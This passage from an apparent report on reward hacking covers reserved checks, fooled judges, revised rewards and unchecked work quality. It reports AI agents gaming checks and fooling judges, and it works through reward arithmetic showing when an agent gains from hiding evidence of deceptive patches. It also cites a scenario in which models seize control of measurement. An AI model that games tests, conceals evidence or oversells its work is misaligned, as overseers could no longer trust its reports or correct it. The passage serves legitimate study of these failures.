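
### What reserved checks can preserve

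Before training, a passing result is evidence of good work because wrong answers pass less often than right ones. Training on the check can remove that difference, as it did in the example with 28 surviving answers. The developer then sees a perfect score whether the model has learned the task or the checker's weaknesses.

A check that never contributes to the reward avoids this direct effect, but it is useful only if it fails in different ways from the check used in training. For the page-count function, a developer who trains on the 10-item test could usefully reserve the 9-item test, but not the 11-item test.

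The same problem affects judges. Gupta and Joshi describe models that were trained against a reasoning judge and also learned to fool the separate "gold" judge meant to measure their true quality. In his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt reports a milder version from his own work. Reviewers seemed to judge a project less accurately when the agents running it had been using periodic reviews to decide what to work on. He presumes that optimising against one kind of review partly carried over to another, though he gives no measurements.

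A reserved check also becomes less reliable when a developer uses it to choose between models. Suppose 20 trained versions are equally good, and chance moves each one's reserved score by about 2 points. The highest score will overstate the winner's quality by nearly 4 points on average, even though no version trained on the test. Scoring the winner again on fresh questions removes that bias, but every further round of choices needs new questions.

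Repairing the training checker helps, but it doesn't restore its independence. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that a model adapts to each repair, which can redirect or hide the pressure to exploit the checker. An experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey supports part of this. Researchers retrained a judge to reject meaningless phrases that had fooled it. This prevented all eight collapses they had seen in training, but a new search still found phrases that the repaired judge accepted 9–31% of the time.

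The rule about reserving checks doesn't apply to a perfect checker, because optimisation can't raise a false-accept rate that is always zero. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty checker with a perfect one. Using the perfect checker every tenth step was enough to rescue most stalled runs, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. The model usually kept the rewarded trick and combined it with correct arithmetic, so the faulty checker remained useless as a measure even after training had succeeded.

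### Later checks and revised rewards

A check made months after the work can use evidence that didn't exist at the time, such as a customer's complaint about a missing page. But it produces fewer training examples, since a test takes seconds and a customer may take months to respond. Each example is also less informative. If the final outcome reflects the agent's patch and 24 other independent changes with equally variable effects, the developer needs about 25 times as many examples to measure the patch's effect as precisely as if the patch were the only change.

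More time doesn't guarantee a better verdict either. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people judged answers from a GPT-4 model and then researched them online. They became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

A developer can train the model on a provisional reward right away and revise that reward as later evidence arrives. This keeps training fast and should make the model better at planning ahead, so developers have a commercial reason to do it.

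It may also create an incentive to tamper with evidence. The argument runs as follows:

1. Training reinforces whatever leads to a higher final reward.
2. When a developer revises rewards, the final reward depends on what people find later.
3. A capable agent may be able to affect what they find, for example by altering logs or weakening tests.
4. Training could therefore reinforce such interference, and a longer period of revision would reward planning further ahead.

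Greenblatt says that today's overselling could lead to a loss of human control, and that one possible way is through lasting tampering with retrospective rewards. He cites a 2022 scenario by AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which models learn to pursue measured quality and eventually seize control of how it is measured. He says the argument has many complications.

Late correction also takes away rewards that an agent would otherwise keep for deception. Suppose an agent can't repair a fault. It earns 0 for admitting this and, at first, 1 for submitting a bad patch with a confident report. If later evidence exposes 60% of such patches and the developer withdraws their reward, the average reward for deception falls to 0.40. An agent that could prevent a quarter of those exposures would average 0.55, while a correct repair would still earn 1.

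In this example, revision makes deception much less rewarding, but it also raises the value of hiding the evidence from zero to 0.15. Admitting failure remains the worst option unless the developer also punishes exposed deception. A penalty of more than about 1.2 would make honesty more rewarding than concealment, but it would also more than double what the agent gains by hiding evidence. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much of the later evidence an agent can reach. Storing logs where the agent can't edit them makes revision safer, but the agent can still mislead the people who read them.

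An incentive also has no effect until the model acts on it. With long delays, the model gets few examples from which to learn tampering or lasting good work. Greenblatt worries that a model could learn a general habit of seeking apparent success from short tasks and carry it over to long ones. None of the training experiments described earlier revised real rewards over months, so there is little evidence about how strong either effect would be.

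### Work with no decisive check

Some qualities have no definitive test, such as whether a program's design will be easy to extend or whether a report addresses the right question, so a reward can cover only the parts of the work that somebody can check. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that gaming the reward is a structural result of limited evaluation, because each fix tends to shift the gaming to something that nobody measures.

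The argument depends on effort being limited. Suppose an agent has ten units of effort to divide between checked and unchecked work, and the value of each part is the square root of the effort it receives. If the agent splits its effort evenly, the total value is 4.5. If it is rewarded only for the checked part, it puts all ten units there, which raises that part's value from 2.2 to 3.2 but lowers the total from 4.5 to 3.2.

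Greenblatt saw behaviour that fits this pattern. His agents tended to avoid testing a finished program from end to end and instead ran narrow tests they were likely to pass. On writing and conceptual problems, which are very hard to check, they seemed to make little effort. A lack of ability may partly explain this, as with the skipped work he described.

Checked and unchecked qualities can improve together. A clear design makes it easier to pass the next set of tests, so rewarding a model for passing tests across a long series of changes to the same program could also reward good design. In METR's maintainer study, some later models improved on code quality as well as test scores, though the study couldn't show what their training had rewarded.

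Splitting a judgement into specific criteria makes more of it checkable, but the list can leave out something important. In a medical study covered by Gupta and Joshi, a weak judge wrongly marked more and more criteria as met as training went on, while a strong judge did not. Even so, judges working without the list preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. The strong judge applied the criteria more accurately, but they still didn't describe well what a reader would want.

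Claims that no source can settle raise a related problem for a research agent's reward. If an undecided claim earns 0, the agent does best by avoiding difficult questions. If it earns 1, vague claims are the safest way to get full reward. If it earns 0.6 and a supported claim earns 1, an agent that gives a precise claim a 50% chance of finding support will do better by writing something nobody can check.
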